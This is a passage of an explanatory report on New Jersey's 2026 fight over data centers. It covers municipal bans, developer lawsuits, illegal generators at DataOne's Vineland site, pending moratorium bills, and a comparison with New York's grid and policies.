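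Dziobek replies to Sherrill that the state shouldn't leave every town to fight developers alone. A small planning board may have to judge a project that uses more electricity than the whole town, with only the developer's figures as evidence. Local control also gives no say to people outside the town. The town can collect the property taxes while residents of the next town hear the cooling fans and customers across the region pay more for power.

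Pham said the Sierra Club and New Jersey Citizen Action backed the governor's approach. Citizen Action had also signed the May letter, so its support for her laws doesn't mean it opposes a moratorium.

### The town bans

Counts of the bans rose quickly:

| Date | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 | More than 25 | Gothamist |
| August 27 | At least 38 | Climate Revolution Action Network |
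| September 2 | 93 | Climate Revolution Action Network |
| October 28 | 122 bans or restrictions | ANJEC |

The count rose from 38 to 93 in less than a week, but Dziobek said many of the additions were existing bans he found through more research. The October figure comes from *AI Data Centers*, a tracker kept by the Association of New Jersey Environmental Commissions (ANJEC), which signed the letter. The tracker lists another 13 measures that towns had introduced but not passed. On December 2, *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026) still put the number at more than 120.

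These bans cover more than a fifth of the state's municipalities, but many of them probably didn't stop any projects. Asbury Park's mayor, Tom Moor, said the decision was "easy" because the city covers 1.4 square miles and has no room for a data center. Towns also copy their neighbors' ordinances. As more towns pass bans, developers have fewer places to build, and the towns without bans are likely to get more proposals.

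ANJEC lists only six municipalities that have passed or proposed moratoriums. State law probably explains why towns prefer bans. New Jersey's Municipal Land Use Law forbids a town to pause development applications unless a health professional certifies a clear and imminent danger, and it limits the pause to six months. A town can change its zoning permanently without meeting that test, so the law encourages the more drastic measure. In New York, by contrast, a town such as Oneonta can adopt a 12-month moratorium.

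### The lawsuits against towns

Developers have sued at least three towns over their bans. National Land Developers sued Andover Township in July, after officials changed the zoning to allow a data center and then banned data centers. Mayor Tom Walsh admits in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) that he was "naive" about how residents would react. Hexa Builders is suing Monroe Township, in Gloucester County, for $300 million because it blocked a 1.6-million-square-foot project after giving it preliminary approval. E. Kahn Development is seeking the same amount from Montgomery Township, where it had an application pending when the ban passed.

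Mount Laurel's mayor, Stephen Steglik, cited the risk of lawsuits when he called a ban "irresponsible" in November. An engineering firm that works on data centers in other states had given $6,500 to the campaigns of Steglik and his running mate, but he said no engineering firm, including that one, had approached the township about building a data center.

Dziobek argues that towns get sued only when they wait for a proposal before passing a ban. The three cases and state law fit that pattern. In New Jersey, the zoning rules in force when a developer submits an application generally govern the decision, so a later ban may not apply. E. Kahn may therefore have a strong case if its application was complete. Formal preliminary approval of a site plan usually gives a developer even more protection.

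Towns routinely use zoning to exclude industries, so Steglik is wrong if he means that a town can never do so. But the planner Beth McManus warned that a town that excludes data centers could lose in court if it hadn't first analyzed why they don't suit the town. A town that copies its neighbor's ordinance may have skipped that analysis.

A state moratorium would have spared towns some of this risk by making the state the defendant. It would also have given towns time to do the analysis.

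### Vineland

The largest dispute is over a data center that was already under construction when the coalition wrote its letter. DataOne is building it in Vineland, in southern New Jersey, to supply computing power to Microsoft under Microsoft's $17 billion deal with the infrastructure company Nebius. Some accounts give its planned capacity as 300 MW, but *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) gives it as up to 350 MW, more than double what the rest of the city uses.

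Construction began in early 2025 without final DEP permits, according to the Sierra Club (2026), and the city excused DataOne from full property taxes for five years. WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reports that Vineland later issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that the company had started work on a liquefied natural gas tank and fuel cells without approval. In August, the planning board approved the tank and fuel cells, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* (2026).

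That month the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal camera beside the site and found at least 45 of its 62 gas generators running. None of the generators had a permit. They were about a mile from two schools, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*.

On September 22 DEP fined DataOne $1.07 million, the state's largest fine against a data center. DEP gave the company 45 days to get permits for its 62 generators or shut them down, and let them keep running in the meantime (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*). The fine was about $17,000 per generator, or 6 cents for every $1,000 of the Microsoft deal. A company could easily treat that as a cost of opening on time.

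DataOne said it disagreed with DEP about the generators but would apply for permits while it switched to fuel cells. The 45 days ended around November 6, and DEP doesn't appear to have announced whether the company met the deadline.

DEP said it hadn't seen the generators when it inspected the site in December 2025. But *NJ data center emitted staggering amounts of air pollution* (Simon, 2026) reports that public records show nearly a year of heavy emissions before the state stepped in. If so, some generators were probably running before the December inspection and the inspectors missed them.

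A moratorium in May 2026 might have blocked the August approval, but it wouldn't have stopped the generators, which were already illegal. Vineland needed earlier inspections and penalties large enough to deter violations. The new reporting law should help a little because operators must now list their on-site power, but an operator willing to run generators without permits might also not report them.

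### Bills still before the legislature

In September lawmakers introduced A5482, which would pause data centers of more than 10 MW for six months. Its threshold is lower than the coalition wanted, but the pause would be much shorter. Six months is probably too short for a serious study, since New York's environmental agency has taken longer just to draft one. It might be long enough to pass a few specific rules, as Kean's wetlands order was.

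The state Senate has passed a separate bill, S-4304, which would bar nondisclosure agreements that hide data center plans from the public, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). The bill would address one of the residents' main complaints without delaying any project. Bills introduced this session can pass until it ends in January 2028. As of December 2, Sherrill was still resisting a statewide moratorium.

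### Two states on different grids

| | New York | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide pause | State environmental permits, from 50 MW | None |
| Data center rates | PSC staff proposals due February 2027 | Law signed in July 2026 |
| Energy and water data | State study under way | Reports every six months |
| Tax incentives | Hochul wants to repeal sales tax exemptions | Tax credit program ended |
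| Grid | Covers one state | Covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. |

Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Hayes that a moratorium has more effect in New York because the state has its own grid. New Jersey's prices are pushed up mostly by what happens in other states. Sherrill complained in September that Virginia was "sucking all the power out of PJM", and no New Jersey law or executive order can prevent that.

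New Jersey's own growth isn't trivial, though. According to the coalition's letter, PSE&G, the state's largest utility, expects its data center demand to rise from 394 MW in 2025 to 3,461 MW by 2031. PJM forecasts roughly 30,000 MW of data center growth across the region between 2024 and 2030, so a halt in New Jersey might remove about a tenth of the total. PJM buys capacity in advance, so prices could in principle fall before any of the canceled centers would have opened.

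New Jersey households would get only part of that benefit, because the lower price would apply across most of PJM's region and they make up about a seventh of its population. At first, the price might not fall at all. In its December 2025 auction, PJM fell about 6,600 MW short of its target even at the highest price it could pay. Removing 3,000 MW of demand would still have left a shortage, so the price would probably have stayed at the maximum.

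The coalition hoped other PJM states would copy a New Jersey moratorium, which would make it much more effective. Virginia's governor instead announced restrictions in September, including limits on the types of power data centers can generate on site.

The grid matters much less for water, noise and air pollution, so a pause in New Jersey would protect people who live near a proposed data center about as well as New York's pause would. Sherrill's laws so far do little for these residents beyond requiring reports and helping their towns negotiate.
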